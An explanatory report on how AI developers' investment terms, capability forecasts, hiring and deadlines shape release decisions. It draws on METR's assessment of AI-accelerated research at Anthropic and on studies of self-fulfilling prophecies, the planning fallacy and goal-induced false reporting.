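
Microsoft's original licence to OpenAI's technology excluded *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore have declared that it had achieved AGI and cut off its largest investor from its best models.

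A 2023 agreement, which leaked in late 2024, reportedly required systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on competition as well as capability. A model could match human experts at nearly everything and still earn little if three competitors sold similar models cheaply, while a less capable model might meet the requirement if it had no competition.

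In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the panel would still have had to settle a question on which experts disagree, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

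After years of trying to define AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026, mostly replacing that condition with dates and a payment cap. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

This change matters for release decisions because it removed a financial reason for OpenAI to get AGI verified early. Verification would have ended the payments under the October terms, but under the April terms OpenAI gains nothing from Microsoft by reaching AGI in 2028 instead of 2029.

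Other investors have also made large payments conditional. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, which Amazon described as commercial. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, has a similar structure.

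| Investor and developer | Paid at the start | Conditional | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Commercial milestones |
| Google in Anthropic | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | Revenue targets |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | Reportedly, a stock market listing or AGI |

Almost three-quarters of the money in these deals is conditional. Only Amazon's deal with OpenAI reportedly includes a capability condition, which is reaching AGI, and OpenAI could list its shares instead. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and a listing is much easier to verify than AGI, so the capability condition may never matter.

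Commercial milestones can still affect when a developer releases a model. Suppose an investor will pay $5 billion if a developer's annualised revenue reaches $100 billion by the end of June. Releasing a model two weeks early could decide whether a developer at $98 billion in May gets the money, but it almost certainly wouldn't help one at $60 billion. The pressure to release early is therefore strongest when the developer is just short of the milestone, and an outsider who doesn't know the terms can't tell when that is.

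The developer also gives up shares in return for the money, so if it misses a milestone it loses some financing, not $5 billion of profit. This would hurt Anthropic much less than OpenAI. Anthropic's conditional funding is at most $50 billion, about a fifth of the cash it had after listing. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion in late 2026, so a $35 billion payment would matter a great deal to it.

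### Hiring for models that don't exist yet

A developer that expects AI to do research soon could hire quickly to build that AI before its rivals do, or stop hiring because it expects the AI to do the work. In January 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would grow its staff much more slowly because it expected to do more with fewer people. But in March, the Financial Times reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year.

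A company that increases its staff by 80% in a year isn't relying heavily on a forecast that it will soon need fewer people. The two plans could still both be sincere. OpenAI might have grown even faster without its agents, or it may have needed people to sell its products to businesses, and coding agents don't replace salespeople.

Anthropic has been hiring quickly and paying very well. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the cost at $107,000 per worker each month, or about $1.3 million a year. At that rate, the $1.7 billion quarterly bill implies a staff of about 5,300. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later.

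If those ratios use revenue from the preceding twelve months, Anthropic had around 2,000 employees in September 2025. Its staff then grew a little under threefold in a year while its revenue grew about thirteenfold. Part of the gap may be due to Claude doing work that new employees would have done. But a software company with a popular product can increase sales much faster than it hires, so revenue per employee would probably have risen anyway.

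There is more direct evidence that Anthropic is using AI as additional labour. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, equivalent to doubling every month. In April, the monthly value passed what Anthropic spent on staff, excluding stock awards. Neely cautions that this value is notional because Anthropic doesn't pay retail prices for its own model.

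Why keep hiring expensive people if agents can do so much? OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. A simple formula shows why. If agents make a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if they did that 80% instantly, it would go only five times faster, because people would still do the other 20% at the old speed. A developer might therefore pay a lot for someone who is good at the remaining 20%, such as choosing which experiments deserve a large share of the chips. If it expected agents to take over that part within a year, hiring that person would make less sense.

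Relying on agents instead of new hires gives Anthropic less flexibility than it gives its customers. Neely notes that a company can cut its metered use of AI in an afternoon, which it can't do with wages. Anthropic, however, has multi-year leases on many of the chips it uses. If it hires fewer researchers because it expects better models, and those models arrive late, it will be short of researchers and still owe the lease payments.

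## Whether forecasts bring about what they predict

If a developer buys chips and hires staff because it expects better models, the chips and staff should make better models more likely. It is much harder to tell how much of the progress would have happened without that expectation. Sociologists were studying this problem long before AI models were sold.

### Bank runs, option prices and promises

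The American sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his best-known example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't turn its loans into cash quickly enough, and it fails.

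This is stricter than everyday usage, because a prediction that would have come true anyway doesn't count.

*An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes an unusually well-documented case. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton developed the theory further. At first, prices on Chicago's new options exchange often differed widely from the formula's. Traders then took printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the floor, bought options that looked cheap and sold those that looked expensive. This pushed prices towards the formula, and within about a decade they matched it closely. Trading also became cheaper and easier over the same period, which would have improved the match even without the sheets.

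MacKenzie also described the opposite effect, *counterperformativity*, in which using a model makes it less accurate. In the 1980s, large investors used the same theory to design "portfolio insurance", a rule for limiting losses by selling as share prices fell. The theory works if prices move smoothly and no seller is big enough to move them. On 19 October 1987, many funds tried to follow the rule at the same time, and US shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall these sales caused. Since then, option prices have matched the original formula less closely, because traders charge extra for protection against another crash.

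In *Promising Technology* (1993), the sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise about new technology becomes a requirement. Engineers promise a result to win funding, the funders put it in their plans, and the engineers then have to deliver it. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review of this research by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, found that shared expectations attract money and coordinate people who have no contract with each other. It also found that early promises are often inflated because modest ones attract little money.

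This is a good description of how a capability forecast leads to a data centre. But most of the research consists of case studies, which can show that a promise brought in money without showing how much the money changed the result.

### A forecast that pays for itself

Suppose an index of AI capability will reach 155 next year if developers spend what they ordinarily would. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so if developers spend m times the ordinary amount, the index reaches

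155 + 10 × log₁₀(m)

Investors who believe a forecast will pay for whatever compute it requires, up to four times ordinary spending.

| Forecast | Spending needed | Spending if investors believe it | Index reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 times | 1 times | 155 |
| 160 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 160 |
| 165 | 10 times | 4 times | 161 |

The forecast of 160 comes true because investors believed it, while the forecast of 165 fails even though they believed it just as firmly.

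Any forecast from 155 to 161 would also have come true, so a forecaster who picked 157 and one who picked 160 could both have had a perfect record. Their accuracy alone doesn't show that either knew anything about AI.

The failed forecast of 165 also led to a better model than the accurate forecast of 160 did. A developer that cares more about its models than its reputation might therefore prefer to exaggerate its forecasts, at least until investors stop believing them.

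If a company forecasts 160 and the index reaches 160, there are three possible explanations:

- Investors' belief paid for compute that developers would not otherwise have had.
- The result was coming anyway, perhaps because researchers found a better training method.
- The company made the milestone easier, for example by dropping a difficult test from the index.

More than one explanation can be true at once. OpenAI's research intern probably involved both real progress and a looser definition. To separate the first two, one can check whether spending rose before progress did and whether rivals without the extra money progressed just as quickly.

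### Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

Moore's law is the best-documented case of an industry working to fulfil a technology forecast. In 1965, Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years.

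Making a new generation of chips takes equipment and materials from many companies. Different companies supply the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, the light-sensitive chemicals, and the tools for etching and testing. A company that has its part ready two years before the others has spent its money too early, and one that is two years late delays the rest.

In the early 1990s, the US chip industry began publishing a shared roadmap to deal with this problem, and by the end of the decade the roadmap had become international. It covered about the next 15 years, giving a date for each generation of chips and listing what every type of equipment would have to achieve by then. Its editors coloured an entry red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture what it called for. Suppliers could see which problems they had to solve and by when, and knew that other suppliers were working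 towards the same date.

Chipmakers treated the dates in the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors as a minimum pace, because a company that only kept up with a public schedule could expect a rival to get ahead of it. The 1994 edition put the 180-nanometre generation in 2001, and the 1997 edition moved it to 1999.

The doubling had continued for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have started it, but it may have sped it up. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who studies the industry, gives coordination through the roadmap some of the credit for the faster pace of the late 1990s, though competition between chipmakers was also fierce then.

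There is stronger evidence that Moore's law depended on people choosing to pay for it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it had in the early 1970s. If chipmakers had stopped hiring, the trend would have slowed. But better chips were very profitable, so companies might have hired the same researchers even if nobody had ever heard of Moore's law.

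The industry's belief in the forecast was eventually not enough to keep chips improving at the predicted pace. From the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer make processors much faster by shrinking transistors, because the chips would overheat. A leading factory came to cost more than $10 billion. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only three were still trying to by the end of 2018. Intel's 10-nanometre chips arrived in volume around three years late. The international roadmap group published its last edition in 2016. A successor group took over some of its work, and chips kept improving, but more slowly.

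The names of chip generations also lost their physical meaning. "180 nanometres" was roughly the size of a feature on the chip, but a "7-nanometre" chip has no important part of that size. A company could therefore reach the next number on schedule with a smaller improvement than people would expect from the number.

AI developers' forecasts help companies coordinate in some of the ways the semiconductor roadmap did, because chipmakers, power companies and lenders all plan around them. But AI developers have no shared public list of things that nobody yet knows how to do, which the roadmap provided in its red entries. A transistor count is also much easier to check than a claim about an automated researcher.

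### Has AI progress followed the money?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, is the nearest thing AI has to a transistor count. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The record rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

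Epoch AI fitted its latest line to records up to June 2026, so later models are a test of it. The line reaches 168.0 on 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The record by then was 174, according to Globaia. The line rises 14 points a year, so the record was about five months ahead of the trend, but still just inside the interval.

The same comparison in mid-August would have given the opposite impression. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 162.5 in June and no public model had beaten it, while the line had risen to 164.5. Three months later, the record was about 6 points above the line. One or two releases can easily make AI progress look as if it is slowing down or taking off.

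A new training method explains the faster improvement in AI capabilities better than increased spending on chips does. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures of progress it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Meanwhile, growth in chip sales slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023.

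This counts against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling claim, in which forecasts attract money, which raises scores. It doesn't rule out a more indirect version, because researchers needed a lot of compute to develop reasoning models, and developers had bought much of it before they knew the method would work.

Revenue can also fund progress without anyone believing a forecast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and then for better models. Leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold,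 so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered far more compute than they could pay for with what they have already earned, so some of those orders must depend on belief in forecasts. If a developer kept this loop going by spending only what it had already earned, it would be responding to demand, and its forecasts would have little effect. How much belief adds to capability depends on how much the extra compute helps, and the best recent evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

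### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's business plan depends on AI speeding up AI research. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks checking how much AI had sped up that research. They held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models.

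METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
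| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

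METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this division very uncertain. If that is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the index estimate, and without AI Anthropic would be going only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, and METR adds that even people who had seen it could interpret much of it in several ways.

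The finding was soon reported without its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks. MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), similarly found that people who relied on the technology without building it were often more confident in it than its engineers were. Lenders and shareholders are in much the same position with AI.

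Several writers have proposed other explanations for the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year that now covers METR's findings, thinks it may be the improvement from reasoning models arriving late at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If each company sped up once, for the same reason, AI assistance isn't needed to explain Anthropic's speedup.

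This explanation fits the public scores well. METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it had seen internal data on Anthropic's training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. More time should help to settle the disagreement, because a one-time change of method would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make the rate keep rising.

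The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a third possibility, in which progress jumped suddenly when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This also fits the points on METR's chart quite well. There are too few models to tell a jump with a modest acceleration from a larger acceleration alone.

Compute offers another explanation, and a more important one for judging whether forecasts fulfil themselves. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers research compute more broadly, including the compute for experiments. He starts from a simple model in which software progress is proportional to

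(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong reason to buy that extra compute. Counting the extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Calculating from the exponents gives roughly the same share, since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

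If Tadepalli is right, a forecast that AI will accelerate research can partly fulfil itself. A company that expects its agents to produce many more ideas orders the compute to test them in advance, so it progresses faster than a company with the same agents that buys nothing until the ideas arrive. This is still quite different from Merton's bank, because the forecast was probably partly true to begin with. Coding agents also sell well, so Anthropic would have built them even if it had never expected them to help its own researchers.

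Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. If better AI was the reason for buying more compute, it isn't obvious whether the resulting progress should be attributed to AI or to compute.

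The factor of two also left Anthropic some choice over wording. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

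OpenAI had good reasons to announce its research intern on time, and its definition of one became easier to meet. Anthropic would have faced extra obligations if it reached two, and it described a borderline result as less than two. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in both the company chose the more convenient description of an ambiguous result.

### Google's opposite finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October. AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily until Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the trend. Google attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

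Google says it put more resources into Argon and got a better result, as with the model that reached 160 in the worked example. But a forecast may not have prompted the spending, since Google also had a fast-growing cloud business and competitors to catch, and either could have justified it.

Google and Anthropic may have been progressing at different rates, but they also measured different things. A lab's agents could help it improve scores on well-specified tasks much faster while hardly speeding up the whole research process, because choosing experiments and waiting for results might still take as long as before. Google also assessed itself, whereas METR was an outside assessor. A finding of rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions about the risks of automated research, which the same document assesses.

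About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do all of that without significantly speeding up development overall, so the two statements can both be true. Much may also have changed in the time between them. But an investor who heard the interview and a regulator who read the October document would form very different forecasts of Google's next model.

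### How earlier forecasts turned out

If belief drove progress, accurate forecasts would tend to be the ones that investors believed. Most of the forecasts that outsiders can grade came from people who weren't investors, and many of those forecasts underestimated progress.

In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI models' test scores for the following summer. Their central prediction for the best score on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They were closer on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57.1% against an actual 67.5%.

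In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which participants predicted when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the typical AI expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

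AI reached this milestone although hardly anyone in the tournament expected it to. Belief may still have mattered, because a self-fulfilling forecast depends on what the people who control the budget believe, and the forecasters weren't paying for the research. Both companies had worked on mathematics for years and presumably thought they had a better chance than 2.3%.

Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development have a mixed record. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though METR said 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

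Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, but by November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that reality was several months ahead of it. The scenario was widely read in the AI industry, so it could in principle have influenced the race it described, but nobody has shown that any company bought more compute because of it.

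Some forecasts were too vague to grade usefully. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that, if trends held, agents might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade". That forecast would be correct whether it happened in 2027 or 2034, which is too wide a range for anyone to use in deciding when to open a data centre.

Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code was too early for most companies, while the forecasts of mathematics scores were too late. Both errors would make sense if, as Amodei argues, AI does well on tests before most businesses have learned to use it. A few examples can't establish this, and people are more likely to remember predictions that went badly wrong.

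Developers' internal forecasts would be far more informative, because those are the ones that determine spending. Anthropic has such forecasts and let METR see some for a future model's metrics, according to the METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. If developers published their forecasts after each release, with the date of the matching compute order, outsiders could check whether the bold forecasts came before or after the large orders.

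### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Merton also described the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because of how people respond to it. Forecasts of AI compute can fail this way through prices. If many developers expect to need far more chips and all order at once, each dollar buys fewer chips than forecast.

Memory chips are the clearest current example. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC estimated in a forecast reported on 3 December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%. The AI data centre buyers who caused the shortage also face higher prices, because they need large amounts of memory too.

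In the worked example, investors will pay for four times the ordinary spending, and a score of 160 requires 3.2 times the ordinary compute. The forecast therefore comes true only if the price of compute rises by no more than about 26%. If developers' combined orders raise the price by 50%, roughly the premium Anthropic seems to have paid for late capacity, investors' money buys only 2.7 times the ordinary compute and the index reaches 159.3.

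A forecast of a chip shortage can bring about the shortage, which makes it much more like Merton's bank run than any capability forecast is. If developers expect chips to run out, they order early and order more than they need, so chips run out. Each developer is acting sensibly, as is a depositor who hears a rumour that the bank is failing and joins the queue to withdraw money. The extra orders also make demand for AI look higher than it is, because developers place some of them in case others buy up the supply.

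Overbuilding can make a revenue forecast wrong even when the technology works. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a more than twelvefold increase each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was roughly doubling each year. Companies borrowed heavily to lay enough fibre-optic cable for the faster growth. The price of carrying data collapsed, and several large firms, including WorldCom, went bankrupt. People eventually used much of the cable, but the companies that had paid for it often didn't benefit.

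The comparison with AI is imperfect because the traffic claim was false when people made it, while Anthropic's revenue did grow about tenfold a year. But if several developers build for tenfold revenue growth, they can't all get it from the same customers. They may then cut prices to fill their data centres, as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026. Price cuts can increase the use of AI and still leave a developer short of the revenue it promised.

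Some people make forecasts hoping they won't come true. According to Brinsa, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. Suppose he expects a dangerous level of capability in 2027, and developers respond by pausing for a year. The capability would then arrive in 2028 at the earliest, and anyone who judged the forecast by its date would call it wrong. The warning could also speed up development if investors take it as a sign that the technology will soon be very valuable and offer developers more money to build it.

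## Studies of targets and deadlines in other organisations

An AI developer cannot make the same release decision both with and without a deadline. Studies of students, listed companies and a drug regulator have come closer to that comparison. How far their findings apply to AI depends mostly on who set the deadline, whether the people doing the checks were independent, and whether anyone would have noticed harm later.

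### Predicting when the work will be done

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects finished late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on Canadian university students. They first asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. These averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who still hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters later.

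The students also gave a date that assumed everything would go as badly as it could, and just over half of them missed that date too. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. A supervisor who multiplied every prediction by about 1.6 would have got the average right.

In a second study, 62 students predicted when they would finish a school assignment with an outside deadline. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. While 39% met their own prediction, 81% met the deadline.

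This is awkward for a company that publishes its predictions. Suppose a developer's engineers expect to finish testing a model in June, and customers need it in September. If the engineers behave like the students, they will finish shortly before September, in time for the customers. But if the company has announced June, it no longer has three spare months to absorb the delay. The engineers might still finish by June, since people tend to meet outside deadlines. However, the researchers recorded when the students finished and not how good their work was, so the study can't show what students give up to be on time.

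The researchers also had students think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about earlier assignments. In a further experiment with 123 students, recalling past assignments didn't make predictions more realistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how the new assignment could end up taking as long as usual. Those students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Individual predictions were still wrong by about two days, but they were too long as often as too short.

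A developer could copy this by asking its testers to explain how the next model's safety tests might take as long as the last one's. This would help less with new tests, because the testers would have no past cases to use.

No safety inspector checked these students' work, and a late thesis mostly hurt the student writing it. The bias probably applies quite well to AI developers, since *Backward planning*, a later study of the same problem, cites evidence of it in work tasks as well as personal and academic ones. But the bias is in people's predictions of how long their own work will take. Forecasters have often underestimated what AI models would be able to do, as they did with mathematics, so a developer could underestimate both a model's abilities and the time needed to test it.

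Rewards also seem to affect how much people underestimate completion times. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, drawing on earlier experiments, reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces this bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. A developer under commercial pressure mostly rewards speed. Buehler and his co-authors also found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Someone outside the development team would therefore be a better choice to schedule safety tests, if the company can accept some idle time.

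### Goals and false reports

A late project does not harm safety if the people in charge admit that it is late. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested how often people admit to missing a goal. In the experiment, 154 undergraduates played seven rounds of a word puzzle, with one minute per round to make as many words as possible from seven letters. One group was told only to do their best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten could reach in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and was offered $2 for each round in which they met it.

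The students then marked their own work with a dictionary, at their own pace and with the experimenters out of the room. The students believed that nobody could connect their answer sheets with their workbooks, but each student's last puzzle had a unique set of letters, so the researchers could match the two without learning anyone's name.

False claims were most common when a student had just missed. These are the rounds in which students made exactly eight valid words:

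| Instructions | Rounds with eight valid words | Rounds in which the student claimed nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| Goal of nine words, no payment | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 a round | 33 | 16 (48%) |

Some of these claims could be honest mistakes. A student who wrote nine words, one of them not in the dictionary, would have eight valid ones and might not notice. The 15% in the first row gives a rough idea of how often that happened. Schweitzer and colleagues also checked for carelessness by counting students who claimed too little. Students with a goal overstated their results more often than they understated them, while the two errors were about equally common among students without a goal.

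The money made less difference than the table suggests. Across all the rounds, students with a paid goal weren't significantly more likely to overstate their results than students with an unpaid one. So a public milestone at an AI developer could tempt people to misreport even if nobody's bonus depends on it.

Even in the paid group, 70% of students never made a false claim. Students could have taken unearned money from their envelopes without claiming to have met the goal, but only one did, and took one extra dollar. They seem to have needed a false claim to justify taking the money. Requiring someone to sign a specific statement about test results might therefore discourage people less than hoped, because the statement itself can become the excuse for going ahead.

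A later experiment supports the main finding. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (2010), Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon found that participants made more false claims when their pay depended on hitting a target than when it rose with each unit they produced.

The closest parallel at an AI developer is a safety test with a numerical threshold that the company's own staff run and grade. If a model may be released with a score below 20 and gets 21, the staff could reasonably wonder whether a question was faulty, but they are less likely to check if it gets 19. This biases the results even if no one lies. But the students worked alone and anonymously, while many people see a model's results, and Schweitzer and colleagues expected a weaker effect where performance is easier to observe. The students' false reports also had no victims.

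### The dispute over goal setting

By 1990, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goals. Most found that people do better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best, on tasks from solving anagrams to drilling and welding.

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers and researchers had paid too little attention to the side effects of setting goals, and that goals should carry a warning label, like a strong medicine. One of its examples was the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford wanted to develop quickly, keep under 2,000 pounds and sell for under $2,000. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the car's fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Critics also often cite Sears, which set difficult sales goals for its car repair advisers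 in the early 1990s. California investigators found that its shops had carried out unnecessary repairs 90% of the time.

Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misreading the research. They argued that goals can fail when managers set too many of them, choose the wrong ones or tolerate dishonesty, and that the solution is to set better goals. Ordóñez and colleagues answered with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*.

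Locke and Latham were right that a few scandals can't show how often goals do harm. Sears and Ford also had other problems, and thousands of companies set sales goals without defrauding anyone. But the critics can be right even if goals raise average performance. A goal could make most people work harder and also lead some of those who narrowly miss it to lie, and a company that measures only output would notice only the harder work.

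In the word-puzzle experiment, the goals had a clearer effect on honesty than on output. Students with goals made about 6 valid words a round, compared with 5.5 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers thought the one-minute limit partly explained this, because goals work largely by making people persist. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that goals can cause false reports, but a poor guide to how much useful work they produce.

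Both sides accept that goals help less with complicated work. A person who has to hit a number straight away may stop experimenting and use the first method that more or less works. Locke and Latham recommend a *learning goal* in such cases, for example finding three ways to solve a problem before choosing one. A learning goal would suit safety testing. Testers asked to find five ways to make a model help with a cyberattack have more reason to look for problems than testers asked to finish the cyberattack tests by Friday, whose deadline encourages them to stop.

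Developers also set targets release after release. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* proposes that a run of difficult goals uses up people's self-control and so leads to more cheating. However, in 2016, 23 laboratories tested the underlying theory, that self-control runs down with use, on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Repeated deadlines might still make staff tired.

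### Adding money to a failing choice

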